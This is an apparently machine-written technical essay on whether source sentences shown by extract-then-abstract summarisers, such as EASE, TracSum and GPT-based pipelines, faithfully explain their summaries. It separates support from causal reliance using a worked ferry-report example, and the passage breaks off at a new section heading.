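# Are the source sentences a summariser extracts a faithful explanation of its summary?

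## What does it mean for extracted sentences to explain a summary?

Automatic summarisation condenses a text into a shorter one that keeps its main information. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes two broad approaches. An extractive summariser builds the summary from passages, usually whole sentences, copied from the source. An abstractive summariser writes new text, so it can paraphrase, generalise and merge as a person writing an abstract would. Copying is easier, and it is safer because rewriting can introduce errors. For example, one news article said Nigeria's new government was confident of thwarting those who contributed to the country's instability, but a neural model used as a baseline in the paper produced a summary saying the government was confident of destabilising the economy.

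Some systems combine the two methods. An extractor selects sentences from the source document, and an abstractor writes the summary in new words. Each can be its own trained network or a prompted step of one large language model. The system can then display the selected sentences, or evidence sentences, beside the summary. *EASE* (Li, Einolghozati and colleagues, 2021), which describes an early system of this kind, calls the extracted passages "explanations" of the summary.

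Extracting sentences before writing a summary is appealing partly because people seem to work in much the same way. Li and colleagues point to older research suggesting that people summarise long documents by first picking out the salient parts and then cutting and rewording them. Extracts also help readers check a summary against its source, whether or not the model used those extracts to write it. Readers can click through from the summary to the source, and in *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) report that pointing readers to concise passages, rather than to whole documents as other systems do, cut the effort of fact-checking by more than half.

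Two collections of news articles recur in the experiments. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with summaries of three or four sentences that stay close to the source wording. XSum pairs BBC articles with a single, heavily reworded sentence. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) found that 36% of the words in XSum summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with reference summaries written by people (*ROUGE*, 2004).

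### A worked example

Suppose that a news report consists of five sentences.

- S1: A ferry ran aground.
- S2: All 84 people aboard were taken off safely.
- S3: The ferry's operator blamed a steering fault.
- S4: Inspectors had warned of the fault in March.
- S5: The coastguard said everyone was rescued by nightfall.

A summariser produces: "Everyone aboard a ferry with a known steering fault was rescued." Beside it, the system displays S2 and S3 as evidence.

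S2 covers the rescue and S3 covers the fault, but neither supports the word "known", since the fault may have been discovered only after the accident. That word depends on S4, which the system does not show. S5 could also have supplied the rescue, so a reader looking at S2 cannot tell whether the abstractor used S2, S5 or both.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

In research on summarisation, "faithful" usually describes the summary. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, treat any part of a summary that the source does not support as a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents the source, and an extrinsic one adds material that the source lacks. Their annotators checked single-sentence summaries of 500 XSum articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. The models were recurrent and convolutional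 networks and early transformers, so the rate is no guide to present systems. This use of "faithful" has lasted, and the evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells a model to label a summary sentence faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. "Consistent" is a clearer word for this property.

Researchers who study how to explain models also use "faithful" to describe explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately describes how the model arrived at its prediction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both senses of the word before adopting this one.

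A summary can be consistent with its source while the explanation is unfaithful. The ferry summary is consistent because the report contains S4, but showing S2 and S3 misinforms the reader if the abstractor took "known" from S4. An explanation can also be faithful when the summary is inconsistent. If the abstractor garbles S3 and writes that people blamed the operator for a steering fault, S3 is still the right sentence to show, because the mistake came from it and anyone trying to repair the system would want to see it.

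It is also possible that no sentence in the document is responsible for a claim. One model that Maynez and colleagues examined wrote of the "2016" London mayoral election, although the article did not give the year. The year was correct, and was presumably parametric knowledge, meaning information the model learned in training. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions when they are true, though over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were erroneous. A faithful explanation would have to leave "2016" without an evidence sentence, which a system built to attach a sentence to every claim cannot do.

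### Plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. Their main example is a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

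Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Showing that users do better at their task with the explanation than without it does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon find the nicer-looking highlights convincing and perform better, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer.

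The temptation is particularly strong with evidence sentences, because the natural check is to read S2, compare it with the summary and be satisfied. Experiments on question answering suggest that people are satisfied with even less. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed participants a commercial chatbot's responses with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but trust was lower when participants checked them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians' judgement that a citation supported an answer predicted whether they deferred to that answer. This result is observational, because the physicians rated the support and the researchers did not vary it. The part of the analysis on resisting the model's advice rests on 48 decisions.

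### Support and reliance

The reader who compares S2 with the summary is checking a relation between two texts. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this corroborative attribution, which we can shorten to support. The paper defines a corroborative evaluator *v*(*z*, *s*) that equals 1 if the source *s* corroborates the claim *z*, and 0 otherwise. Depending on how strict the standard is, *z* may have to appear word for word in *s*, be a valid paraphrase of something in *s*, or follow logically from *s*.

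This definition does not refer to the model. Worledge and colleagues note that the same set of supporting sources would still apply if a different model had produced the same output. S2 supports the claim that everyone was rescued whether a language model or a journalist wrote the claim. Support alone therefore cannot explain why a particular model wrote a particular sentence, however closely the source matches it.

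Extracted sentences explain a summary only if the summariser relied on them. Reliance is a causal relation, meaning that without the evidence sentence, the summary would have been different or less probable. Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution and define it for training documents, by comparing a model with a counterfactual one trained without the document. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to sentences in the input, which requires no retraining. One deletes a sentence and measures how far the probability of the original statement falls. Removing part of the input like this is called ablation.

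What counts as a different output is partly a matter of choice. Worledge and colleagues describe a model that answers a question about the moon's diameter with "3,475 kilometers". If outputs are compared by meaning, a counterfactual answer of "3,475,000 meters" would count as the same output, but "At least 3,000 kilometers" would count as a different one. Likewise, an abstractor that isn't given S2 might write that everyone reached safety by nightfall, which would make the same claim as the original summary in different words.

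The ferry report also shows a weakness in deleting one sentence at a time. S2 and S5 both mention the rescue, so deleting either one might leave the summary unchanged, and a careless tester would conclude that the abstractor relied on neither. Deleting both would show that it relied on at least one of them.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) defines a citation as faithful if the document was among those the model received, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on it. This definition suits a reader who wants to verify a claim, but it is too strict for explaining behaviour, because the garbled S3 would fail the test despite having caused the error. For that purpose, a faithful explanation needs only to report correctly what the output depended on, whether or not that evidence supports the summary.

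Wallat and colleagues also describe a case in which a document supports the answer but the model did not rely on it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model produces "Berlin" from parametric knowledge and then cites a retrieved document containing the same fact. They call this post-rationalisation. A model that used the document would give the same answer and citation, so a single output cannot distinguish the two cases. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that researchers have to examine the model's internal computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues and Wallat and colleagues instead alter the input and observe what changes, which can at least rule out some explanations. Neither approach has settled how to test faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can reach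 different conclusions, and calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found.

### What the abstractor reads

The scope for an unfaithful explanation depends heavily on what the abstractor can read. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence and found the terminology inconsistent. They sort systems by how they get their evidence, for instance through retrieval before or after writing, or directly from the prompt. Summarisation mostly belongs in the last category, which doesn't specify how much of the document the abstractor can read. There are three main designs.

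In a hard bottleneck, as in EASE, the abstractor receives only the evidence sentences from the document. Given only S2 and S3, it cannot have relied on S4 or S5, so "known" must be a guess, or a pattern learned from other news stories, that happened to agree with the report.

In a marked document, the abstractor receives the full text with the evidence highlighted. The system of Slobodkin and colleagues first copies out relevant passages and groups them into clusters, one for each planned sentence. It then writes each sentence from its cluster and the sentences already written. Throughout, the passages are marked within the source documents, so the system also receives the surrounding text. Slobodkin and colleagues argue that because the passages direct the writing, they "de facto serve as attributions". This seems to claim too much, because an abstractor can follow the highlights on S2 and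 S3 and still take "known" from S4, which is unmarked in the same prompt.

With attached evidence, the abstractor reads the whole document and the system adds the evidence sentences during or after the writing. In the version *LAQuer* (2025) describes, the user selects a span of the finished text and receives the matching source passages. Such a search might return S2 because it resembles the summary, even if the abstractor had used S5. Wallat and colleagues call evidence that a system finds after writing unfaithful by design. They allow only that citations a model generates along with its text may be faithful, without any guarantee. Asking the model afterwards which sentences it used does not solve the problem. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, object that this is circular, because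 the answer comes from the same process that the user wants to verify.

"Unfaithful by design" fairly describes a search for source sentences that resemble the summary, but it is too sweeping for all methods applied after the summary is written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also start from a finished response, but they score source passages by measuring the effect of deleting them. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanatory from causal faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision process, even if it was produced afterwards. Causal faithfulness also requires the output to depend on the explanation, so the explanation must at least come first. A hard bottleneck and a marked document meet that minimum. Evidence attached afterwards cannot be causally faithful, though it may still identify the right sentences.

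### Why these sentences?

Why the extractor chose these sentences is a separate question from why the abstractor wrote what it wrote. The evidence sentences do not explain the extractor's choice, even where a hard bottleneck makes them the abstractor's only source. In the ferry case, the extractor had all five sentences available, but it chose S2 over S5 and dropped S4, the only sentence to suggest that someone could have prevented the accident.

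The extractor could choose sentences for a poor reason. In CNN/DailyMail, the opening of an article is already a very good summary by the usual measure, ROUGE. See and colleagues found that the first three sentences scored 40.3 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, while their best model scored 39.5. An extractor trained on such articles might pick S2 because it is near the top and pass over S4 because it comes later, with little regard to the content of either. A reader who sees S2 and S3 cannot tell whether this happened. To find out, the reader would need an explanation of the extractor's own choice, and the extractor's input is the whole report.

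## How do summarisers that extract first and then write work?

An extractor's choices depend on what its training rewards. Its builders can train it on examples of sentences that a person or a rule has marked as important. They can also train it together with the abstractor, so that it learns to pick sentences from which the abstractor writes better summaries. EASE, which Li and colleagues built in 2021 from the language model BART, trains the two together. It is the clearest system to follow step by step because it is a hard bottleneck and its extracts are meant as explanations.

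Li and colleagues were dissatisfied with earlier systems' explanations and wanted whole passages instead. Some systems pointed to attention weights, which measure how strongly a network links each word it writes to each word it reads, while others highlighted scattered single words. Neither gives a reader much to check.

### The information bottleneck

The design rests on a principle that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek set out in 1999. Given some data *x* and something *y* that one wants to predict from it, the idea is to compress *x* into a representation *z* that keeps only what helps to predict *y*. In EASE, *x* is the article, *y* is the summary that a person wrote for it, and *z* is the evidence. Training aims to minimise

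*I*(*x*; *z*) − *β* *I*(*z*; *y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is how much of the article survives in the evidence, and it should be small. The second is how much the evidence reveals about the summary, and it should be large, hence the minus sign. The constant *β* sets the exchange rate between them. If it is close to zero, the best evidence is no evidence at all, and if it is very large, the best evidence is the whole article.

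In the ferry report, an ideal bottleneck would keep S2 or S5 but probably not both. Either sentence establishes the rescue, so the other would take up space and add little that helps predict the summary.

*BottleSum* (West, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) had already used the principle to shorten single sentences. West and colleagues reasoned that a good short version keeps what matters to the surrounding text, so they used the next sentence of the document as *y*. Unlike EASE, their method doesn't need summaries written by people.

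### The mask and the two losses

Nobody can compute the mutual information between two texts directly, so Li and colleagues approximate it. They write the evidence as

*z* = *m* ⊙ *x*

where *m* is a string of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies it with the article position by position. A one keeps a token (a word or part of a word), and a zero blanks it out. One version of EASE decides token by token, and another decides sentence by sentence and blanks every token in a rejected sentence. The sentence version is the one that matters here, because it alone produces evidence sentences.

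The first part of the training loss, the task loss, rewards good summaries:

*L*_task = E[−log *q*(*y* | *m* ⊙ *x*)]

Here *q* is the probability that the abstractor gives to the human-written summary after reading only the unmasked text, and E is the average over the masks that the extractor might draw. On its own, this loss would teach the extractor to mask nothing, since more text makes the summary easier to predict. A second part, the sparsity loss, therefore puts a price on the extractor's choices:

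*L*_sparsity = Σⱼ KL[*p*(*z*ⱼ | *x*), Bernoulli(*π*)]

*p*(*z*ⱼ | *x*) gives the extractor's probability of keeping item *j*. Bernoulli(*π*) is a weighted coin that comes up "keep" with probability *π*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the extractor's probability is from *π*, and it is zero when the two are equal. Li and colleagues call *π* the sparsity budget, although a higher value means more text is kept. They set it between 0.3 and 0.5.

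At *π* = 0.3, the penalty is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20, for an item the extractor is certain to keep, and about 0.36 for one it is certain to drop. The extractor will only keep an item with confidence if this lowers the task loss enough to offset the difference. At *π* = 0.5, the setting behind the main results, the penalty is 0.69 either way, so an extractor that confidently keeps the whole article incurs the same penalty as one that confidently keeps half of it. EASE instead limits the evidence to half with a cut-off applied after training.

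The full loss is *L*_task + *β* *L*_sparsity, whose two terms stand in for the two halves of the bottleneck. The better the abstractor predicts the summary from the evidence, the higher the lower bound on *I*(*z*; *y*), while the KL term sets an upper bound on *I*(*x*; *z*). A larger *β* favours sparsity in this loss, but it favours prediction in the original objective. Li and colleagues saw similar results for *β* from 1 to 10 and used 5.

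Li and colleagues also make the simplifying assumption that, given the article, the extractor decides on each item independently. S2 and S5 could both score highly because both report the rescue, and choosing S2 would not lower the score of S5. The extract might then contain both and leave out S4, the only source for "known". Li and colleagues accept this redundancy because the abstractor can still remove it from the summary, but a reader of the evidence still sees two sentences for one claim.

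### Training and use

Drawing a mask is a random, all-or-nothing step. Neural networks learn by calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and that calculation cannot pass through a coin toss. Li and colleagues get round the problem with a device called Gumbel-softmax. If one adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probability of "keep" and, separately, to that of "drop", then picking the larger is equivalent to tossing the extractor's weighted coin. The device replaces "pick the larger" with a smooth function:

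*z*ⱼ* = exp((log *p*(*z*ⱼ = 1 | *x*) + *g*₁)/*τ*) / Σᵢ exp((log *p*(*z*ⱼ = *i* | *x*) + *g*ᵢ)/*τ*), with *i* = 0, 1

The *g* terms are the noise, and *τ* is a temperature. The result lies between 0 and 1 and moves closer to one end as *τ* shrinks. EASE uses *τ* = 0.01, which puts most results very close to 0 or 1. During training, the system blends each token with a blank in that proportion, so the abstractor's errors can be used to train the extractor.

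The extractor is the six-layer encoder of BART-base, and it scores each sentence using a marker placed at the start of the sentence. The abstractor is BART-large, a larger version of the same model. Using BART-base as the abstractor instead lowered the sentence version's ROUGE-1 score from 43.88 to 42.42. A larger extractor only made training unstable.

EASE encodes the selected text again from scratch, without the rest of the article. It does this because the extractor and the abstractor are both transformers, networks that represent each word by a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. After the extractor has read the whole ferry report, its representation of "fault" in S3 may contain information about the March warning in S4. If the abstractor reused these representations, information from masked sentences could reach the summary through the visible ones. Encoding the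 selected text separately prevents this, but the explanation could still be unfaithful for other reasons.

After training, EASE no longer selects items at random. It ranks them by score and keeps the top *π* per cent. In the experiments with different budgets, the sentence version also kept at least three sentences, so that the abstractor would have enough text to summarise when documents were short. A budget of 40 per cent would select two sentences from the five-sentence ferry report, and this minimum would raise that to three.

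### How good the summaries are

On CNN/DailyMail, restricting the abstractor to half of the article barely lowered the summaries' scores. The table compares BART-large, which receives the whole article, with the sentence version of EASE trained at *π* = 0.5. For the last three rows, Li and colleagues gave the abstractor of that same trained EASE model only three sentences.

| What the abstractor reads | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
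|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article (BART-large) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 |
| Top-scored half of the article | 43.98 | 20.95 | 40.78 |
| Three top-scored sentences | 41.37 | 18.58 | 38.18 |
| First three sentences | 40.84 | 18.16 | 37.71 |
| Three random sentences | 31.46 | 10.04 | 28.92 |

ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order.

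Half of an average CNN/DailyMail article is about six times as long as the summary it is supposed to explain. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) puts the average article at 717 tokens and the average reference summary at 57. An extract that long shows readers which half of the article they can ignore, but very little about where a particular claim came from. The extract can be shorter, since a model trained to keep 30% still scored 43.38 on ROUGE-1.

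The gap was larger on XSum, where the sentence version scored 41.82 on ROUGE-1 and BART-large scored 45.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to the heavy rewording in XSum summaries, which makes it harder for an extractor to learn what to select. Consistent with this, Liu and Lapata (2019) report in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* that even selecting the single sentence in each XSum article that best matches the reference summary scores only 29.79. The token version of EASE scored 42.70, somewhat better than the sentence version, perhaps because it can select key words from anywhere in the article.

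The three-sentence tests are more informative about the extractor. Its choices score only half a point higher than the opening of the article, which is respectable in a dataset whose openings are hard to beat. Replacing the extractor's top three sentences with random ones lowers the summary's score by about ten points, so the abstractor clearly depends on what it receives.

The fall in ROUGE from 43.98 to 41.37 is a problem for anyone who wants to show readers a short explanation, because the abstractor was evidently using information from sentences below the top three. Some of the loss may be due to training, since this abstractor had learned to write from half-articles rather than from three sentences. Either way, a lower ROUGE score can show that a summary got worse when the abstractor had fewer sentences to work from, but not which sentences the original summary had relied on.

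### What the annotators judged

Li and colleagues also ran a human study in which three annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated results for 200 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5. The three top-scored sentences received 4.45 for relevance, and the first three sentences of the article received 4.38. Summaries from the sentence version scored 4.86 for consistency with the source, about the same as BART's 4.89, but they scored lower for capturing the key points, at 3.80 against BART's 4.13. Li and colleagues suspect that selecting whole sentences loses some key information, and describe a trade-off between relevance and explainability.

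The EASE paper concludes that EASE extracts better explanations than simple baselines do, but its study does not support a claim that strong. Annotators judged whether the three extracted sentences were the most important ones in the article, so their answers would have been the same whatever summary the system had written. Nobody asked them whether the sentences supported the summary or whether the abstractor had relied on them.

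The annotators also saw only three sentences, selected for their convenience, while the abstractor that wrote the rated summaries had read half of the article. If the ferry report were longer and the summary took "known" from the seventh-ranked sentence, the annotators could correctly rate the top three as highly important without noticing anything missing. And a margin of 0.07 over the article's opening would be weak support even for the claim about importance.

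The version in the proceedings of a November 2021 workshop has a more modest title that omits "with Explanations". In its abstract, Li and colleagues describe summaries that "can be traced back to an extractive summary", which fits what they built better.

### Labels made from word overlap

Unlike joint training, most ways of training an extractor need labels that show which sentences to extract. Summarisation datasets pair an article with a summary but do not record which sentences the writer drew on, so researchers make pseudo-labels, which are guesses at those sentences. Liu and Lapata used a greedy procedure that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the source sentence that most increases the set's ROUGE score against the reference summary. The chosen sentences become positive examples for the extractor, and all the others become negative ones.

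Suppose a person had written the ferry summary, "Everyone aboard a ferry with a known steering fault was rescued." If the procedure scores matches on single words, it picks S3 first, for "ferry", "a", "steering" and "fault". It then picks S5, for "everyone", "was" and "rescued", and stops because no third sentence adds enough matching words to make up for its length. It leaves out S2 because "taken off safely" shares no words with "rescued". It leaves out S4 because the only matching word there is "fault", which S3 already covers. S4 is the only sentence that could justify "known", and an extractor would learn from this example to reject it.

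Greedy search can also miss the best-scoring set. *Text Summarization with Oracle Expectation* (2022) compares greedy search with a broader search on three datasets and finds that roughly 8% to 20% of the greedy labels were not the top-ranked ones. But better labels did not consistently produce a better summariser. The more basic limitation is that ROUGE labels describe a match between the article and a human's summary. They are created before the abstractor writes anything, so they don't show what it will rely on.

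When Li and colleagues added pseudo-labels to EASE as an extra training loss, ROUGE-1 for the sentence version rose from 43.98 to 44.10. Training with the abstractor alone had apparently already given the extractor most of the benefit of the labels. Pseudo-labels are still used, however. *AugAbEx* (2025), for example, describes a pipeline that turns human-written summaries of legal cases into extractive ones. It compares every sentence of the case document with every sentence of the summary on three kinds of ROUGE and keeps the best matches as candidates.

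### Evidence marked by people

For *ExplainMeetSum*, Kim, Cho and Na (2023) asked people which source sentences a summary rests on, using QMSum, a collection of 232 meeting transcripts with queries and summaries. They argue that an extractor trained on the final summary alone picks sentences that do not convincingly explain it. Their annotators marked two kinds of evidence for every sentence in the human-written summaries. Central evidence matches the sentence's key information. If the summary says that team members will do their individual work, the central evidence is the project manager telling them to do so. Peripheral evidence is relevant but takes a step of reasoning, as when the manager asks what a standard remote control usually does and the summary lists the buttons. The average summary sentence had 2.72 central and 1.22 peripheral evidence sentences, which suggests that a display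 with one source sentence per claim will often be incomplete.

Kim and colleagues used the central evidence to train Multi-DYLE, an extension of an earlier summariser called DYLE. Its extractor scores every sentence of the transcript and passes the top 30 to a generator, which does the abstractor's job. For each word, the generator makes a separate prediction from each of the 30 sentences and blends the predictions:

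*P*(next word) = Σₛ *w*(*s*) *P*(next word | *s*)

The weights *w*(*s*) sum to one and change from word to word. During training, one loss pulls the extractor towards the labels, and another pulls its scores towards the average weight the generator gave each sentence. The second loss is relevant to faithfulness because it gives the extractor some information about what the generator drew on, which neither word overlap nor a human annotator can supply.

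The system scored 35.93 on ROUGE-1 when its extractor was trained on pseudo-labels and 36.63 when it was trained on human-marked central evidence. With two extractors, one trained on each kind of label and each contributing 15 sentences, it scored 37.55. Human labels helped modestly, but two existing summarisers that Kim and colleagues list for comparison scored higher, at 37.9 and 37.80.

The quality of the evidence improved more clearly. The 30 sentences from the extractor trained on central evidence included 52% of what the annotators had marked as central, compared with 38% for the extractor trained on pseudo-labels. But only about 12% of the 30 were central evidence, so a reader would have to find the three or four that matter.

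Kim and colleagues also propose the reverse task, in which a model receives a finished summary and has to find its evidence. Their model scored 51.63 on the human-written summaries using F1, a measure that combines the share of selections that are correct with the share of the evidence found. It scored 20.48 on summaries from the best version of Multi-DYLE. Part of that drop is an artefact of the scoring, because the evidence was marked for the human summary, and a summary that makes different claims needs different evidence. All human-marked evidence has this limitation, because it shows which sentences support a person's summary, while a model may write a different summary or arrive at the same one in a different way.

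*TracSum* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a more recent system on labels that people had checked. Mistral Large, a commercial language model, drafted short summaries with cited sentences for 500 abstracts of melanoma trials, one for each of seven aspects such as dosage or side effects. Six annotators then rated the 3,500 summaries and their citations, and 741 items went back for revision. The system, Track-Then-Sum, consists of two separately trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The tracker classifies whether a sentence is relevant to a given aspect, and the summariser writes from the sentences the tracker selects.

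This setup has two advantages over EASE as a source of explanations. First, the evidence is short. The abstracts average about ten sentences, and a summary that has anything to report cites fewer than two of them. Second, the tracker processes each sentence separately, so its choice can depend only on the sentence, the aspect and the model's training, whereas the score for S2 in EASE may depend on anything in the article.

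By the annotators' standard, 77.0% of the sentences that Track-Then-Sum cited were correct, compared with 63.8% for GPT-4o. Its summaries were less complete, covering 67.1% of the facts in the reference summaries, while GPT-4o's covered 74.0%. Giving the summariser the full abstract as well raised coverage to 79.8%, but let it use sentences that had not been extracted. Chu and colleagues think the gain may come from abbreviations and technical terms that the abstract explains elsewhere. When they ran the tracker after the summary was written, it found 62.2% of the correct citations, down from 74.6%. Choosing sentences first therefore gave better citations, at least as measured by agreement with people.

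### Pipelines built from prompts

A large language model can extract and then write without special training. Yuan and Zhang tested this with GPT-4.1, using two prompts. The first asks for the most salient sentences, copied word for word, with a limit that rises from three for very short documents to 14 for long ones. The second asks for a summary that preserves the facts in these sentences. It also includes the original document, so the model can draw on the rest of the text too.

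The extract seems to have strongly guided the summary. Two doctoral students rated five systems' summaries of scientific papers, tables and how-to articles. The extract-first summaries were the most concise (4.42 out of 5) and the least complete (2.77). Summaries from a plain request scored 4.03 for conciseness and 3.82 for completeness. In one example, the extract-first summary of an article on cutting vegetables into thin strips left out the final cut. Yuan and Zhang blame the extraction step, although the document given to GPT-4.1 still contained that instruction. This suggests that the model relied on the extract, but they did not test this by swapping or removing the evidence. Their results also give reason for caution about automatic ratings, because an automated judge gave the extract-first summaries 4.99 for consistency, while the students gave them 3.98, the lowest score of the five.

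*Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that extract-first systems handle long hospital records better. But it also reports that they have trouble selecting sentences and produce less coherent summaries, because the abstractor has to make sense of disconnected sentences. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (August 2026) reverses the order. A language model writes several candidate summaries, and an optimiser then selects sentences from them. The selected sentences are the model's own text, so they cannot serve as source evidence.

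*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest recent pipeline, built for intelligence analysts, who must know the source of anything they report. The work goes back to 2023 and uses GPT-3.5 Turbo. A program called occams first extracts sentences up to a fixed total length. GPT-3.5 then rewrites them as a readable paragraph, under instructions to keep to the facts and add nothing. The extract is roughly as long as a normal summary, so the model has little to do except paraphrase. For news articles, the extract is about 100 words, or five sentences, a much tighter limit than half of an article.

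The paraphrased extracts overlapped with human summaries about as much as GPT-3.5's summaries of the full documents did. To test attribution, a second program picked the three source sentences most similar in meaning to each summary sentence, and three analysts judged whether these supported it. On news articles and cyber-security reports, the analysts found full support for at least 74% of the sentences in the paraphrased extracts. On a messier collection of social media posts and news about disasters, they found it for 58.9%. In all three collections, full support was more common than for the full-document summaries. The analysts also saw fewer contradictions on the news articles, 5.6% against 13.3%, but with only 30 summary sentences per system, those percentages represent five judgements and twelve.

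The test favoured the paraphrased extracts. For these, the program picked three sentences from an extract of about five, so the analysts saw most of what GPT-3.5 had read. For the ordinary summaries, the program had to search whole documents. The pipeline also records only that the whole paragraph came from the extract, so the link between a particular summary sentence and its three source sentences is still a guess based on resemblance.

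The narrow bottleneck and the strict instructions did not prevent every error either. One source sentence described a widow as having been married to an alleged gunman for almost ten years, but the paraphrase described her as having known him for that long. In a cyber-security report, a "likely" compromise of a network became "highly likely".

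## Does hiding the rest of the document guarantee a faithful explanation?

A hard bottleneck seems to guarantee a faithful explanation without any testing, because an abstractor that never received the rest of the document must have written the summary from the evidence sentences. Researchers on text classification call such explanations "faithful by construction". Their systems have a selector, which picks a few pieces of the input as a rationale, and a predictor, which reads only the rationale and assigns a label such as "positive review". In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) conclude that the rationale is a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other text. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to describe EASE's extracts as explanations.

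### The argument step by step

The evidence sentences are the only part of the document that the abstractor receives, and text that a component never receives cannot directly affect it. The rest of the document therefore had no direct effect on the abstractor, but this does not yet show that the evidence sentences explain the summary.

The gap is easier to see in the formula for the probability of a summary. If *x* is the document, *z* an extract and *y* the summary, then

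*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z *p*(*z* | *x*) *q*(*y* | *z*)

Here *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the extractor picks *z* after reading the document, and *q*(*y* | *z*) is the probability that the abstractor writes *y* from *z*. The sum is over all the extracts the extractor might pick.

The document does not appear in *q*, so the design guarantees that, once the selection is fixed, rewriting every unselected sentence would not change the abstractor's behaviour. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this property "certification of exclusion". But the whole document still appears in *p*(*z* | *x*), so an unselected sentence can affect the summary by changing the selection.

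Suppose the extractor picks S2 and S3 from the ferry report 80% of the time, and S2 and S5 the other 20%. The abstractor mentions the steering fault 90% of the time when it receives S3, and never otherwise. The chance that the summary mentions the fault is therefore 80% × 90%, or 72%. If somebody edits S4 to say that inspectors had found nothing wrong in March, an extractor that reads the whole report might score S3 lower and pick it only 30% of the time. The chance of a mention would then fall to 27%, even though S4 is in neither extract and the abstractor hasn't changed.

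Chu and colleagues' tracker narrows this route by judging each sentence separately. An edit to S4 could then add S4 to the extract but could not affect whether S3 is included.

The abstractor may also receive more information than the evidence sentences contain. In one version of EASE, Li and colleagues replaced every hidden token with a mask token, which may show the abstractor where the hidden text was and how long it was. The masks could then reveal that S2 and S3 came near the top of the report, which in a news article is a clue to their importance. Li and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the hidden tokens and saw no significant difference in the results. Passing on only the selected sentences, joined into a new text, removes most of this information.

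### What the guarantee leaves out

Hiding the rest of the document guarantees that the abstractor did not read the unselected sentences, but the abstractor may not use all of the selected ones. Given S2, S3 and S5, it might write about the rescue from S5 and ignore S2. An extractor could even satisfy the guarantee by selecting the entire document, which would make the explanation useless.

The abstractor may also write things that come from none of the evidence sentences, because *q* depends on what the model learned in training as well as on *z*. The abstractor may use this parametric knowledge to replace information that the bottleneck removes. Annotators rated summaries from the version of EASE that selects individual tokens slightly lower for consistency than those from the sentence version, 4.77 against 4.86. Li and colleagues suspect that the abstractor made up details to fill the gaps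 between the selected words.

Finally, the guarantee does not explain the selection. Jain and colleagues concede that their method cannot readily explain why the selector chose a rationale, or how the predictor used it. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that the inability to explain the selector's choice is enough to reject the claim that such models are interpretable by design. They ask what remains interpretable if the selector is a black box, since everyone already accepts that the predictor is one. They compare the rationale with the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final layer. That list also condenses the input and determines the output, but few people would call it an explanation.

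The comparison seems a little unfair to rationales. Knowing that the abstractor never received S4 would help someone correct the ferry summary more than a list of numbers would. But Zheng and colleagues also describe a worse problem, in which the rationale's words have nothing to do with the prediction.

### Signals hidden in the selection

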